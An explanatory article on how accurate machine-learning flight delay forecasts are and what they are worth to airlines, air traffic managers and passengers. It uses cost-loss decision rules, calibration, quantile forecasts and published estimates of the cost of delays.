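# The reliability of machine-learning flight delay forecasts and their use by airlines, air traffic managers and travellers

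## Flight delays, delay forecasts and the people who could act on them

Flight delay forecasts estimate how late a flight will leave or arrive. Airlines, airports, air traffic managers and travel apps can all use them. Early forecasters relied mostly on conventional statistics. In *A Review on Flight Delay Prediction*, Carvalho, Sternberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 134 works on the subject and noted growing use of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past flights and applies them to upcoming flights.

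A delay forecast helps only if someone acts on it, for example by loading more fuel, holding an aircraft at its gate or booking an earlier flight. Each of these actions takes time or money, even if the delay never happens. How good a forecast has to be therefore depends on who is using it and what they can still do when they receive it.

### What counts as late

Departure delay is the actual minus the scheduled time of leaving the gate, and arrival delay is the same difference for reaching the gate. Either is negative when the flight is early. Lemay and Bastin (2026), in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*, count an aircraft as departed once it leaves the gate, even if a tractor is pushing it. A flight can therefore depart on time and still spend forty minutes in a queue for the runway. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Reporting Carrier On-Time Performance (1987-present)*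 counts a flight as arrived when the pilot sets the parking brake.

The United States and Europe both count flights with small delays as on time, but their cut-offs differ slightly. A US flight is on time if it runs less than 15 minutes behind schedule. ACI EUROPE, the trade association of European airports, counts flights up to 15 minutes and 59 seconds late as on time.

Many flights are late only because their aircraft arrived late from its previous flight. This knock-on delay, which the industry calls reactionary delay, also spreads through crews and connecting passengers. Suppose an aircraft is scheduled for four two-hour flights in a day, with 50 minutes on the ground between flights. The crew needs at least 40 of those minutes, and the pilots can make up 5 minutes in the air. A technical fault delays the first flight by 45 minutes.

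| Flight | Scheduled departure | Actual departure | Departure delay | Arrival delay | In US statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 07:00 | 07:45 | 45 min | 40 min | Late: airline's fault |
| 2 | 09:50 | 10:20 | 30 min | 25 min | Late: aircraft arrived late |
| 3 | 12:40 | 12:55 | 15 min | 10 min | On time |
| 4 | 15:30 | 15:30 | 0 min | 5 min early | On time |

One fault made two flights late by the official count and inconvenienced the passengers of a third. If the schedule had left only 40 minutes between flights, the delay would have lasted all day. This is why airlines give attention to the "first wave", the first flights of the morning. EUROCONTROL's *Data Snapshot #59 on better "first wave" performance* attributes part of Europe's improvement in 2025 to earlier boarding and gate closing on these flights, and to airlines putting punctuality ahead of waiting for connecting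 passengers.

### How often flights are late, and why

In the first half of 2026, 76.1% of US domestic flights arrived on time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026). The department's figure for all of 2025 was 76.4%, down from 78.1% in 2024, and monthly figures in 2025 ranged from 69.2% in July to 83.1% in September. CBS News, in *Summer air travel could be rough* (2026), reported that an analysis by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found 2025 the worst year since 2014, with one flight in twelve arriving at least an hour late.

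European punctuality looks almost the same as US punctuality. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic across Europe, reports in its *European Aviation Overview* (2026) that 76.1% of arrivals were on time in 2025, 3.5 percentage points better than in 2024 and 2 points worse than in 2019. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the US percentage covers only domestic flights and counts cancelled flights as not on time.

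The most detailed figures on the causes of delays are the US ones for June 2026, when about 166,600 of 671,781 scheduled flights were late. By the U.S. Department of Transportation's counts, 40% of the late flights were delayed by a late-arriving aircraft, 30% by a problem within the airline's control, such as maintenance or crew, and 26% by the "national aviation system", which covers heavy traffic, airport operations, air traffic control and ordinary bad weather. Extreme weather accounted for 4%, and security for a fraction of 1%. The 4% figure greatly understates the effect of weather, because ordinary storms are counted under the national aviation system and afternoon delays that follow from a morning storm are counted under late-arriving aircraft.

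The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Percent of Flight Delay by Delay Cause* shows that late aircraft also caused around 40% of delayed arrivals throughout 2010–2019. But airlines differ a great deal. In June 2026, late inbound aircraft delayed 17.3% of all Southwest's flights and only 5% of those in Delta's network. In Europe too, ACI EUROPE's *Airport Performance Network* lists knock-on delay as the main cause of delays in 2025, followed by airline causes.

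The spread of delays matters to a forecaster as much as the share of late flights. In December 2025, 40% of European arrivals were at least five minutes early and 4.6% were more than an hour late, according to partial airline data collected by EUROCONTROL (2026). At the large international airport that Lemay and Bastin studied, the average delay was 21 minutes and the standard deviation was 67 minutes. A few very long delays raise the average well above the delay of a typical flight.

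### What a forecaster knows, and when

The forecast horizon is the time between issuing a forecast and the scheduled departure or arrival. The information available to a forecaster differs sharply across four ranges of this horizon.

**At booking**, weeks or months ahead, a forecast can draw only on the schedule and past performance. The airline, route, hour, weekday and season give some information about likely delays. Lemay and Bastin found that punctuality at the airport they studied fell in the late afternoon and evening, in July and August, and again in winter. US travellers already have a crude forecast of this kind. Most airlines and travel agencies use reservation systems that show a one-digit code for each flight, and an 8 means that the flight arrived on time between 80% and 89.9% of the time in the latest reported month.

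**Days ahead**, only a few more inputs are available. *Probabilistic Pre-tactical Arrival and Departure Flight Delay Prediction with Quantile Regression* (Dalmau, De Falco and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for Geneva airport that uses 14 inputs, including the aircraft type, the ground handling company, the number of other flights scheduled in the same hour and the expected number of passengers. The model leaves out weather because forecasts made several days ahead are often wrong. It also cannot include knock-on delay, because the airport does not yet know which individual aircraft will fly each flight.

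Most of the missing information becomes available from the day before the flight. Airports' own weather forecasts cover the next 24 hours, and the commercial forecasts that Lemay and Bastin used cover the next 48 hours and are updated every six. Air traffic managers set most of their flow restrictions, which limit traffic into a busy airport or stretch of airspace, on the day before or the day itself. European airlines reveal the aircraft's registration when they file the flight plan, and Dalmau and colleagues note that they tend to wait for the best weather and network information before filing. An airline can see its planned aircraft assignments sooner, though it may change them.

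**In the last 90 minutes** before departure, the inbound aircraft is often in the air or already at the gate. In the example above, at 11:10, 90 minutes before the third flight's scheduled departure, the aircraft is on its way and due at 12:15. Anyone who can see its position and knows that it needs 40 minutes on the ground can work out a 12:55 departure without machine learning. Problems at the gate or a change in the flow restrictions could still alter that time.

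### Four forms of forecast

A forecaster can express the same expectation in several ways. Here is one invented evening flight in all four.

| Form | Forecast for the flight |
| --- | --- |
| Yes or no | It will be on time |
| Minutes | It will be 15 minutes late |
| Probability | It has a 30% chance of being at least 15 minutes late |
| Quantiles | 5%: 8 minutes early; 25%: 2 minutes early; 50%: 5 minutes late; 75%: 19 minutes late; 95%: 70 minutes late |

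The top two rows both follow from the quantiles, although they seem to contradict each other. Each quantile is a delay that the flight should stay below with the stated probability, so "on time" is the more likely outcome for this flight. But the small chance of a very long delay raises the average to about 15 minutes. A model that predicts the median instead of the average would give 5 minutes for the same flight. A forecast in minutes therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it estimates the average or the median.

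Probabilities and quantiles keep information that the simpler forms discard. A yes-or-no forecast is usually a probability with a cut-off applied, often 50%. A user whose break-even probability (the chance of delay above which acting should be worthwhile) is 20% would want a lower one. Quantiles also describe the size of the delay. Dalmau and colleagues chose the same five quantiles as in the table to cover both ordinary and extreme days. They point out that an airline's costs do not rise in proportion to delay, so a manager choosing between alternatives needs to know the likelihood of a long delay as well as the expected delay. All of this assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match what happens.

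### How a model learns from past flights

Delay forecasts are often made with boosted decision trees. Training starts by giving every past flight the same forecast, say the average delay of 15 minutes. The program subtracts that from each flight's actual delay, which leaves an error of +25 for a flight that was 40 minutes late and −15 for one that was on time. It then builds a small decision tree, a short series of questions such as "does it leave after 17:00?" and "is it July or August?", chosen to best group flights with similar errors. If summer evening flights ran 12 minutes later than forecast on average, the program raises their forecasts by a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, then recalculates the errors and fits the next tree to them. After hundreds of rounds, the forecast for a new flight is the starting average plus the corrections from every tree. The person training the model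 has to limit the number and depth of the trees, or the later ones will fit chance patterns in the past data that won't recur.

To get quantiles, the researcher changes how the program scores its errors. Dalmau and colleagues used the pinball error, which for an actual delay $y$, a forecast $\hat{y}$ and a quantile $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha \max(y-\hat{y},\,0) + (1-\alpha)\max(\hat{y}-y,\,0).$$

For the 95% quantile, a forecast 10 minutes too low receives a penalty of 9.5, and one 10 minutes too high receives a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore raises the forecast until about 19 in 20 flights have delays below it. The method does not assume that delays follow a particular distribution, which is useful when they are as lopsided as these.

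A fair test of a forecasting model uses flights that were not in its training data. Dalmau and colleagues trained their model on the earliest 80% of their Geneva flights and tested it on the rest. A random split would have made the test easier, because flights from the same stormy afternoon could have appeared in both sets. They also removed flights from March 2020 to July 2021, when the pandemic had made traffic abnormal. The model can only repeat patterns in its training flights, so it cannot adjust to such a break on its own.

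### The users and their decisions

Airlines, air traffic managers and passengers could act on a forecast. Airports could too, mainly to plan staff shifts and ground handling. The moments below are typical and vary with the airline, the airport and the length of the flight.

| User | Decision | Latest moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Add minutes to the scheduled flight or ground time | Before tickets go on sale, months ahead |
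| Airline | Place a spare aircraft or standby crew | The evening before |
| Airline | Change the route or load extra fuel | One to two hours before departure |
| Airline | Swap aircraft between two flights | About an hour before departure |
| Airline | Cancel the flight | Up to departure, but hours earlier if later flights are to benefit |
| Airline | Hold a flight for connecting passengers | When the doors close |
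| Air traffic manager | Plan staffing and reroutes | The day before to a few hours ahead |
| Air traffic manager | Start a ground delay program | Before the flights to be held take off |
| Air traffic manager | Stop all departures to an airport | Minutes ahead |
| Passenger | Choose an earlier flight or a longer connection | At booking |
| Passenger | Move to another flight | While seats remain and the fare or airline allows it |
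| Passenger | Set out for the airport later | A few hours before departure |

At an airline, a duty manager monitors the fleet and decides whether to cancel or retime flights, while a dispatcher plans each flight's route, fuel and the alternate airports it could divert to. Under US rules, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the flight, and both must agree that it can go safely. The dispatcher also monitors the flight in the air and warns the crew of changes. Extra fuel allows for circling or diverting, but its weight makes the aircraft burn more on every flight that carries it.

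Air traffic managers balance total traffic against the capacity of airports and airspace, mostly by delaying or rerouting flights before take-off. This is called air traffic flow management. In the United States it is done by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. When an airport cannot take all its arrivals, the FAA can start a ground delay program. Suppose that 60 flights an hour are due and low cloud cuts the landing rate to 30. The FAA assigns landing slots at the lower rate in scheduled order, so the sixtieth flight, due at the end of the first hour, lands at the end of the second. Its new departure time is its landing time minus the flying time, so it spends the hour of delay at the gate instead of circling. Airlines may exchange slots among their own flights.

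Such a program depends on a forecast because flights have to be held hours before the cloud affects landings. If the cloud lifts early, flights have been delayed unnecessarily and landing slots go unused. But if the FAA waits until it is sure, the long flights will already have taken off and can no longer be held. EUROCONTROL, in Brussels, similarly assigns take-off times to manage traffic in crowded airspace as well as at airports. These measures delayed European flights by an average of 2.4 minutes in 2025. Limits on airspace along the route accounted for 1.7 of those minutes, against a target of 0.9.

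Passengers have the fewest options and usually the least information, because they do not see the airline's plans for its aircraft or the air traffic managers' intentions until someone publishes them. Their easiest response to a forecast of a two-hour delay is to leave home later, but this is risky. The forecast does not change the check-in deadline, and the flight may still leave on time if the airline finds another aircraft.

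## When a forecast is worth acting on

An airline deciding whether to act on a delay forecast faces the same kind of problem as a town that must decide whether to grit its roads before it knows whether they will freeze. Meteorologists have studied this problem for a century, and their standard tool is the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Allan Murphy developed it further from the 1960s onwards.

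### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an airline can pay a cost $C$ in advance for a countermeasure. A late flight causes a loss $L$ if the airline has done nothing, and the countermeasure removes a share $e$ of that loss. Let $p$ be the chance that the flight will be late if the airline does nothing. Doing nothing then costs $pL$ on average. Acting costs $C$ for certain, plus $p(1-e)L$ for the part of the loss that the countermeasure cannot remove. Acting is cheaper when

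$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

The break-even probability is $C/(eL)$, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent. If $C$ is larger than $eL$, the ratio exceeds 100% and the countermeasure is never worth its cost. Meteorologists often assume that acting prevents the whole loss ($e = 1$), which reduces the ratio to $C/L$, the cost-loss ratio.

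In an invented case, one flight in five is late, each late flight costs 10,000 euros, and a 2,000-euro countermeasure removes 80% of that loss, or 8,000 euros. The break-even probability of delay is 2,000/8,000, or 25%, so taking the countermeasure on every flight would lose money.

With no forecast beyond that average, the airline can only treat all flights alike. Never acting costs an average of 2,000 euros per flight (a fifth of 10,000). Always acting costs 2,400, because the airline spends 2,000 on every flight and still loses 2,000 on each late one, so it should never act. With a perfect forecast, it would act only on the flights that were going to be late, at 4,000 euros each, or an average of 800 euros over all flights. A forecast can therefore save this airline at most 1,200 euros per flight on average.

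Now suppose a model flags a quarter of the flights, which each have a 60% chance of being late, while the rest have a 6.7% chance. The airline acts only on the flagged flights, which then cost an average of 3,200 euros each, while the others cost an average of 667 euros. The average over all flights is 1,300 euros, so using the model saves 700 of the possible 1,200 euros, or 58%.

Meteorologists call this percentage the relative economic value of a forecast. Zero means the forecast is no more useful than knowing the average rate, 100% means it is perfect, and a negative value means users would be better off without it. Papers on the newest AI weather models still use this measure, including *GenCast* (2023), on a Google model for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on heavy rain in the next six hours.

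### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The same model looks much less impressive when judged by accuracy. Predicting that the risky flights will be late and the others on time is correct for 85% of flights, compared with 80% for predicting that every flight will be on time. That five-percentage-point improvement corresponds to a 35% cut in the airline's costs.

The mismatch arises because accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed delay as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). That would be right for a user with a break-even probability of 50%, but for this airline a false alarm wastes 2,000 euros and a missed delay wastes 6,000 (the 8,000 it could have prevented, less the 2,000 it would have spent). Suppose a weaker model separates a quarter of flights with a 40% risk of delay from three quarters with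 a 13.3% risk. Neither group is more likely than not to be late, so the most accurate yes-or-no forecast is still "on time" for every flight, and the model does not improve accuracy. Yet acting on the 40% group cuts the airline's average cost from 2,000 to 1,700 euros. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers there.

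The value of a forecast also depends on who is using it. An operator with a break-even of 70% would never act when using the two-group model, because even the risky flights have a probability below 70%. One with a break-even of 5% would act on every flight, because even the safe ones have a probability above 5%. The model changes neither operator's decisions, so it has no value to them. It helps anyone whose break-even lies between 6.7% and 60%, and it helps most at 20%, where it achieves 62.5% of the possible saving. Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast always has the highest relative value for users whose break-even equals the average rate of the event, because without it they have the least basis for deciding whether to act.

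The same is true of real weather forecasts. Richardson examined a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, from the European weather centre ECMWF in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio around 0.3 could obtain up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, and those below 0.2 or above 0.6 obtained none. The centre's probability forecasts for the same rain helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own cut-off. This matters in aviation because break-even probabilities there can be very low. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel. If the break-even probability is lower than the average rate, the sensible default is to act every time, and a forecast saves money only by identifying flights safe enough to leave alone.

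### When the stated probabilities are wrong

We have assumed so far that the model's probabilities are true. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a forecast as perfectly calibrated if, for every stated probability $v$, the event happens in a share $v$ of the cases given that probability. They show that a user who knows only the forecast can treat a calibrated probability as if it were the true one, so the same break-even applies.

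Poor calibration can make the two-group model useless or harmful. If the model gives the risky flights a 20% chance instead of 60%, they fall below the break-even of 25%, so the airline never acts and its costs return to the 2,000 euros per flight it would pay with no model. If instead the model gives the safe flights a 30% chance, the airline acts on every flight and pays 2,400 euros per flight, 400 euros more than with no model.

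Miscalibration costs money only if the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting loss equals the preventable loss times the distance between the true probability and the break-even. For a risky flight that is 8,000 × (0.60 − 0.25), or 2,800 euros, which averages out to the missing 700 euros over all flights. A model that exaggerates and gives the two groups 90% and 0% costs this airline nothing, since every decision stays the same. An operator with a break-even of 5% would lose money, because it would wrongly leave the "0%" flights unprotected.

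This kind of fault is fairly easy to repair. If an analyst finds that 60% of past flights given a 20% chance of delay were late, they can change the model's 20% forecasts to 60% without retraining it. The airline can instead keep the faulty numbers and lower its cut-off for acting to, say, 15%. Both repairs require enough past forecasts to reveal the error, and the second also requires that flights with higher forecast probabilities are in fact more likely to be late.

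A useful forecast must be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is the extent to which forecasts for individual flights depart from the average. Gopalan and Hu note that a forecaster who always gives the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but if that rate is 20%, giving every flight a 20% chance of delay helps no one. Sharpness is worthless without calibration, because anyone can produce very sharp forecasts by assigning 0% and 100% at random. Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

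Flights in a calibrated group can also have very different risks. Suppose a tenth of the "6.7%" flights actually have a 40% risk, perhaps because they use a gate with unreliable equipment, and the rest have about 3%. The group average is still right, so relabelling changes nothing. But if the airline could find that tenth and act on it, it would save another 90 euros per flight, averaged over its whole schedule. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the statistical error from such differences within a group the grouping loss, and reducing it takes a better model or more information. Testing calibration separately for each airport, season or airline is a partial check, since a model that is well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated in winter.

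### Scores for probability forecasts

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a late flight as 1 and an on-time flight as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 20% chance of delay scores 0.64 if the flight is late and 0.04 if it is on time. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

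The next table applies it to the invented airline. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and true probability, in percentage points.

| Stated chance for risky / safe flights | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost per flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 6.7% (true) | 0 | 0.107 | €1,300 |
| 90% / 0% | 12.5 | 0.133 | €1,300 |
| 20% / 6.7% | 10 | 0.147 | €2,000 |
| 60% / 30% | 17.5 | 0.148 | €2,400 |
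| 20% / 20% (the average) | 0 | 0.160 | €2,000 |

Both of the broken models have better Brier scores than the plain average, although one is worthless to this airline and the other costs it money. The calibration error is also misleading, because the exaggerated forecasts in the second row have a larger error than the useless ones in the third but lead to all the right decisions.

The Brier score condenses the interests of many users into one number. If users' break-even probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast's percentage improvement on the Brier score of the plain average would equal the share of the possible saving that they capture together. This is 33% for the calibrated model, compared with 58% for the airline in the example. The gap can be far wider for rare events. Richardson describes forecasts of very heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts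 improved on the Brier score by only 6%, but users with low cost-loss ratios could still get around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. The score equals the uncertainty of the event itself, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. In the example, the calibrated model scores 0.160 + 0 − 0.053 = 0.107. The split is useful because it distinguishes miscalibration, which can be fixed by relabelling the forecast probabilities, from a lack of information. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends the method to forecasts of whole distributions.

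An airline that knows its costs can skip these summaries and score forecasts in money. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, do this for a machine-learning weather model and a conventional one. They used each forecast to choose the cheapest action in three tasks (frost protection, heat protection and selling wind power), then measured the actual cost and how far it was from the cost the forecast implied. With the model in the third row of the table, for instance, the airline would expect to lose 1,000 euros per flight but would actually lose 2,000. Raeth and Ludwig found that the ranking of the two weather models could change even between tasks that looked alike. They invented the cost functions because they could find no published ones, so the study doesn't show how often rankings change for real users.

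Theorists are also trying to measure calibration in a way that takes account of the user's decision. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes checking calibration over ranges of stated probabilities, such as everything above 25%, because a decision usually depends only on which side of a cut-off the forecast falls. A range also has the practical advantage of containing many more past flights than a single stated value.

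### How many minutes to plan for

Some countermeasures come in amounts. An airline has to choose how many minutes to add to a schedule, or how many minutes of extra fuel to load. Suppose each minute too few costs $c_s$ and each minute too many costs $c_x$. Adding one more minute to a buffer of $q$ minutes saves $c_s$ if the delay turns out longer than $q$, and wastes $c_x$ if it does not. If $F(q)$ is the probability that the delay is at most $q$, another minute is worth adding as long as $c_s(1-F(q))$ is greater than $c_x F(q)$. The best buffer $q^*$ is where the two are equal:

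$$F(q^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_x}.$$

The best buffer is therefore a quantile of the delay forecast. Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

The invented evening flight from earlier has a 75% quantile of 19 minutes, a 95% quantile of 70 minutes and an average expected delay of 15 minutes. If a missing minute costs the airline 30 euros and an unused one costs 10, it should plan for the 75% quantile. If a missing minute costs 190 euros and an unused one still costs 10, it should plan for the 95% quantile. Planning for the average would allow too little time in both cases.

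The formula gives a practical meaning to the pinball error, which Dalmau and colleagues used to train their Geneva model. When $\alpha$ is set to $c_s/(c_s+c_x)$, the pinball error equals the user's cost divided by $c_s+c_x$, so comparing two models' errors at that quantile also compares their costs to the user. The Geneva model's five quantiles can therefore serve five users with different costs at once.

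Quantiles also work for yes-or-no decisions. In weather forecasting, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should act when the 90% quantile exceeds the harmful level (*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, 2015). Similarly, an airline that wants to avoid delays of 15 minutes or more and has a break-even probability of 25% should check whether the 75% quantile reaches 15 minutes. For the evening flight this quantile is 19 minutes, so the airline should act.

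Airlines appear to set their timetables in roughly this way. In *Where did the time go?*, Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018) fitted the formula to the scheduled durations of about 43 million US domestic flights from 1997 to 2017, and it accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Much of that variation is simply between long and short routes, so the figure makes the formula look better than it is. The change over time is more informative. Scheduled durations grew by 8.1%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 45% of the growth to airlines planning for a higher quantile, and hardly any to longer flying times.

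The formula can also be used to infer an airline's relative costs from its schedule. If the scheduled time covers only 40% of a flight's likely durations, the airline is acting as if a missing minute cost two thirds as much as an unused one. *The Impact of Airline Flight Schedules on Flight Delays* applied this reasoning to US flights in 2007 and concluded that airlines systematically "underemphasize" delays. The airlines may instead have calculated correctly using their own costs, while passengers bore much of the remaining cost of delays.

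The formula assumes that every missing minute costs the same. That isn't true of fuel, because a small shortfall can force a diversion that costs thousands of euros. The planner therefore has to use the whole delay distribution to calculate the expected cost of each possible amount of fuel, and choose the cheapest. Planners can make this trade-off only with fuel above the legal minimum.

### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

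A decision can usually be postponed, but the cost-loss rule treats it as the last chance to act. A duty manager who sees a 40% risk in the evening can act at once or wait for a better forecast in the morning, when acting will cost more. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the model to this case, with the example of an outdoor event that is cheaper to cancel on Thursday than on Friday.

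The method is to start with the later decision and work backwards. In the morning the manager will face the ordinary rule, with a higher cost $C_{\text{later}}$ and so a higher break-even. In the evening, the manager therefore needs two numbers. One is $p'$, the chance that the morning forecast will exceed the morning break-even. The other is $\hat{p}$, the chance that the flight will be late even though the morning forecast did not exceed it. Adding partial protection to the condition of Jewson and colleagues, acting in the evening is better if

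$$C_{\text{now}} < p'\,C_{\text{later}} + (1-p')\,\hat{p}\,eL.$$

With the airline's figures, acting in the evening costs 2,000 euros, and the 40% risk is above the 25% break-even, so the airline should act under the simple rule. If the same countermeasure costs 3,000 euros in the morning, the break-even rises to 37.5%. If the morning forecast is equally likely to be 70% or 10%, the airline would act at 70% but not at 10%. The right-hand side, the expected cost of waiting, is then 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 8,000, or 1,900 euros. Waiting is 100 euros cheaper, despite the higher morning price. If the morning price were above 3,200 euros, acting in the evening would be better.

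There is therefore no reason to act early if acting later costs no more and works as well. To decide whether to wait, the manager needs to know both the evening probability and how much it is likely to change overnight. If the morning forecast were certain to be 40% again, waiting would only add to the cost. A forecasting service could estimate the likely change from its past forecasts.

Jewson and colleagues tried the method on real temperature forecasts, and it led to better decisions overall than three simpler schemes, although the best of these did better in some settings. The savings may be modest. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) estimated that planning for future forecasts would reduce the expected costs of hurricane preparations by up to 8% in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, compared with reapplying the simple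 rule at each update.

Being able to act later can be worth as much as a better model. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) found that for some places that need 48 to 72 hours to prepare for a storm, each six-hour reduction in that time could lower the rate of false alarms by more than 10%. For an airline, the equivalent might be a standby crew that can reach the airport in one hour instead of three.

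### What the rule takes for granted

An airline rarely knows exactly what a delay will cost. If the loss in the example could be anywhere from 6,000 to 20,000 euros, the break-even would range from 42% down to 12.5%. The two-group model's forecasts of 60% and 6.7% lie outside this range, so the airline's decisions would stay the same. The uncertainty matters only for flights with a forecast inside the range. Flores and colleagues similarly propose comparing models by averaging their losses over the plausible break-evens instead of over all values from 0% to 100%. A harder problem is that the loss can be linked to the risk. A delay on a stormy day may cost more because later flights are full, so an airline that uses its year-round average loss would act too seldom on the worst days.

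The $p$ in the rule is the chance of a delay if the airline does nothing, but models learn from past flights in which airlines often intervened. If dispatchers have always protected the flights most at risk, the records will show few delays for those flights, and a model trained on them may give those flights a low probability of delay. If an airline trusted this probability and stopped protecting them, the delays would return.

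The rule assumes indifference to risk, because it minimises the average cost over many decisions. This is reasonable for an airline with hundreds of flights a day, but less so for a passenger on the way to a wedding. Richardson shows that users who especially want to avoid a large loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. A traveller might sensibly pay 100 euros for an earlier flight to avoid a 5% chance of losing 1,500 euros, although the expected loss is only 75 euros. The argument is weaker if the countermeasure sometimes fails outright, because the worst outcome is then to pay for it and still suffer the whole delay, which can make a cautious person less willing to act.

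Delays and countermeasures link flights that the break-even rule treats as independent. Preventing a delay on an aircraft's first flight of the day also protects its later ones, so $L$ should include the knock-on delay. If five flights are above the break-even and the airline has one spare aircraft, it has to choose between them. It should use the aircraft where it expects to prevent the largest loss, which may not be on the flight most likely to be late. A 30% risk of losing 30,000 euros (an expected loss of 9,000) outranks a 60% risk of losing 10,000 (an expected loss of 6,000). A single storm can also delay forty flights at once. The average cost per flight might still match the forecast if each delay cost the usual amount, but spare crews and hotel rooms may run out before the fortieth, making the later delays more expensive.

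## What delays and countermeasures cost

The break-even rule requires estimates of what a countermeasure costs and of the loss it can prevent. There are many estimates of the loss, but they measure different things. Airlines publish much less about the cost of their countermeasures, although their operating costs allow some rough calculations.

### The cost of a minute

The usual American figure for the cost of delay comes from Airlines for America, the trade association of US airlines. Its *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) reports that operating an aircraft in 2024 cost an average of $100.76 per minute of block time (taxiing plus flying).

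| Item | Cost per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Pilots and flight attendants | $35.23 |
| Fuel | $33.06 |
| Maintenance | $18.30 |
| Aircraft ownership | $10.19 |
| Other | $3.98 |

The association takes these costs from the accounts that airlines file with the government. They are averages for running an aircraft, not the extra cost of running it late. An aircraft waiting at its gate burns almost no fuel, so a minute there costs at most $68, and the airline pays for the aircraft whether it moves or not. The average leaves out extra gates and ground staff, hotel rooms, rebooking and knock-on delays. It is therefore too high for a short wait at the gate and probably too low for a long delay.

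The largest omission is passengers' time. The FAA recommends valuing it at $47 an hour, so a minute's delay to 150 passengers costs them about $118 in total, more than it costs the airline. An airline that counts only its own costs will therefore act less often than an air traffic manager who also counts the passengers' costs. The value of time is uncertain. EUROCONTROL lists different values for different travel purposes, drawn from national studies that used different methods.

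Cook and Tanner, of the University of Westminster, built the European reference values from the bottom up, estimating what a delay adds to an airline's costs by type of aircraft and length of delay. The original study, *Evaluating the true cost to airlines of one minute*, drew on information from airlines including easyJet, KLM and Lufthansa, and from aircraft lessors and ground handlers. The later edition covers 15 aircraft types at 2014 prices. Its average for delays caused by air traffic flow management is about 100 euros a minute. Prices in the euro area have risen by roughly 30% since 2014, so the figure would be about 130 euros today if airlines' costs have risen at the same rate.

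The European average resembles the American one only by coincidence. The European figure includes what delayed passengers cost the airline, both in "hard" costs such as rebooking and compensation and in "soft" costs such as losing customers to competitors, but not the value of the passengers' own time. The passenger costs are also the weakest part of the estimate, because Cook and Tanner found little new evidence on them and only adjusted their 2010 values for inflation. This weakness matters because passenger costs usually exceed those of crew and maintenance, according to *The cost of delay to air transport in Europe*, which also found that longer delays cost more per minute.

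### National totals

A study for the FAA produced the best-known US total, which is $32.9 billion for delays in 2007. Travel Agent Central's *Air Traffic Crisis Looms* attributes $16.7 billion of this to passengers, $8.3 billion to airlines and $3.9 billion to trips that people avoided because of delays. Most of the remaining amount, about $4 billion, is the indirect cost to the wider economy. The passengers' share includes time lost to cancellations, missed connections and longer schedules as well as to late flights. Airlines for America cites a $33 billion estimate for 2019 from the FAA and the university research group Nextor.

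The staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee also estimated the cost of delays in 2007. They added airlines' operating costs, the value of passengers' time and losses to other industries, and reached a total of $40.7 billion (Business Travel News, *2007 Flight Delays Cost U.S. $40.7 Billion*, 2008). That is almost a quarter more than the FAA study found for the same year.

*Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), by the global airline association IATA, gives a much smaller figure. It estimates that FAA-related delays cost airlines and passengers a total of $10.9 billion from 2015 to 2025, or about $1 billion a year. The estimate covers only one group of causes and leaves out schedule padding, passengers' knock-on delays and costs to the wider economy.

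These totals are not estimates of how much forecasts could save. A thunderstorm can close a runway even when it is forecast perfectly, and an airline that uses a forecast to avoid a delay still has to pay for the countermeasure.

### Why the cost rises in steps

The cost of a delay can stay nearly the same for half an hour and then jump. An estimate based on an average cost per minute misses this jump, because a 40-minute delay always comes out twice as costly as a 20-minute one.

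Missed connections are the most common reason that a few extra minutes of delay can cost much more. Suppose a passenger has 60 minutes to change planes and needs 35. With a delay of 25 minutes the passenger still makes the connection, but with 26 the passenger misses it, and the next flight may be four hours later. Crew duty limits have a similar effect. The law caps a crew's working day, and if another ten minutes would exceed the cap, the airline has to find another crew or cancel the flight. Night curfews can turn a short delay into an overnight one. Frankfurt, for instance, allows no scheduled flights between 23:00 and 05:00.

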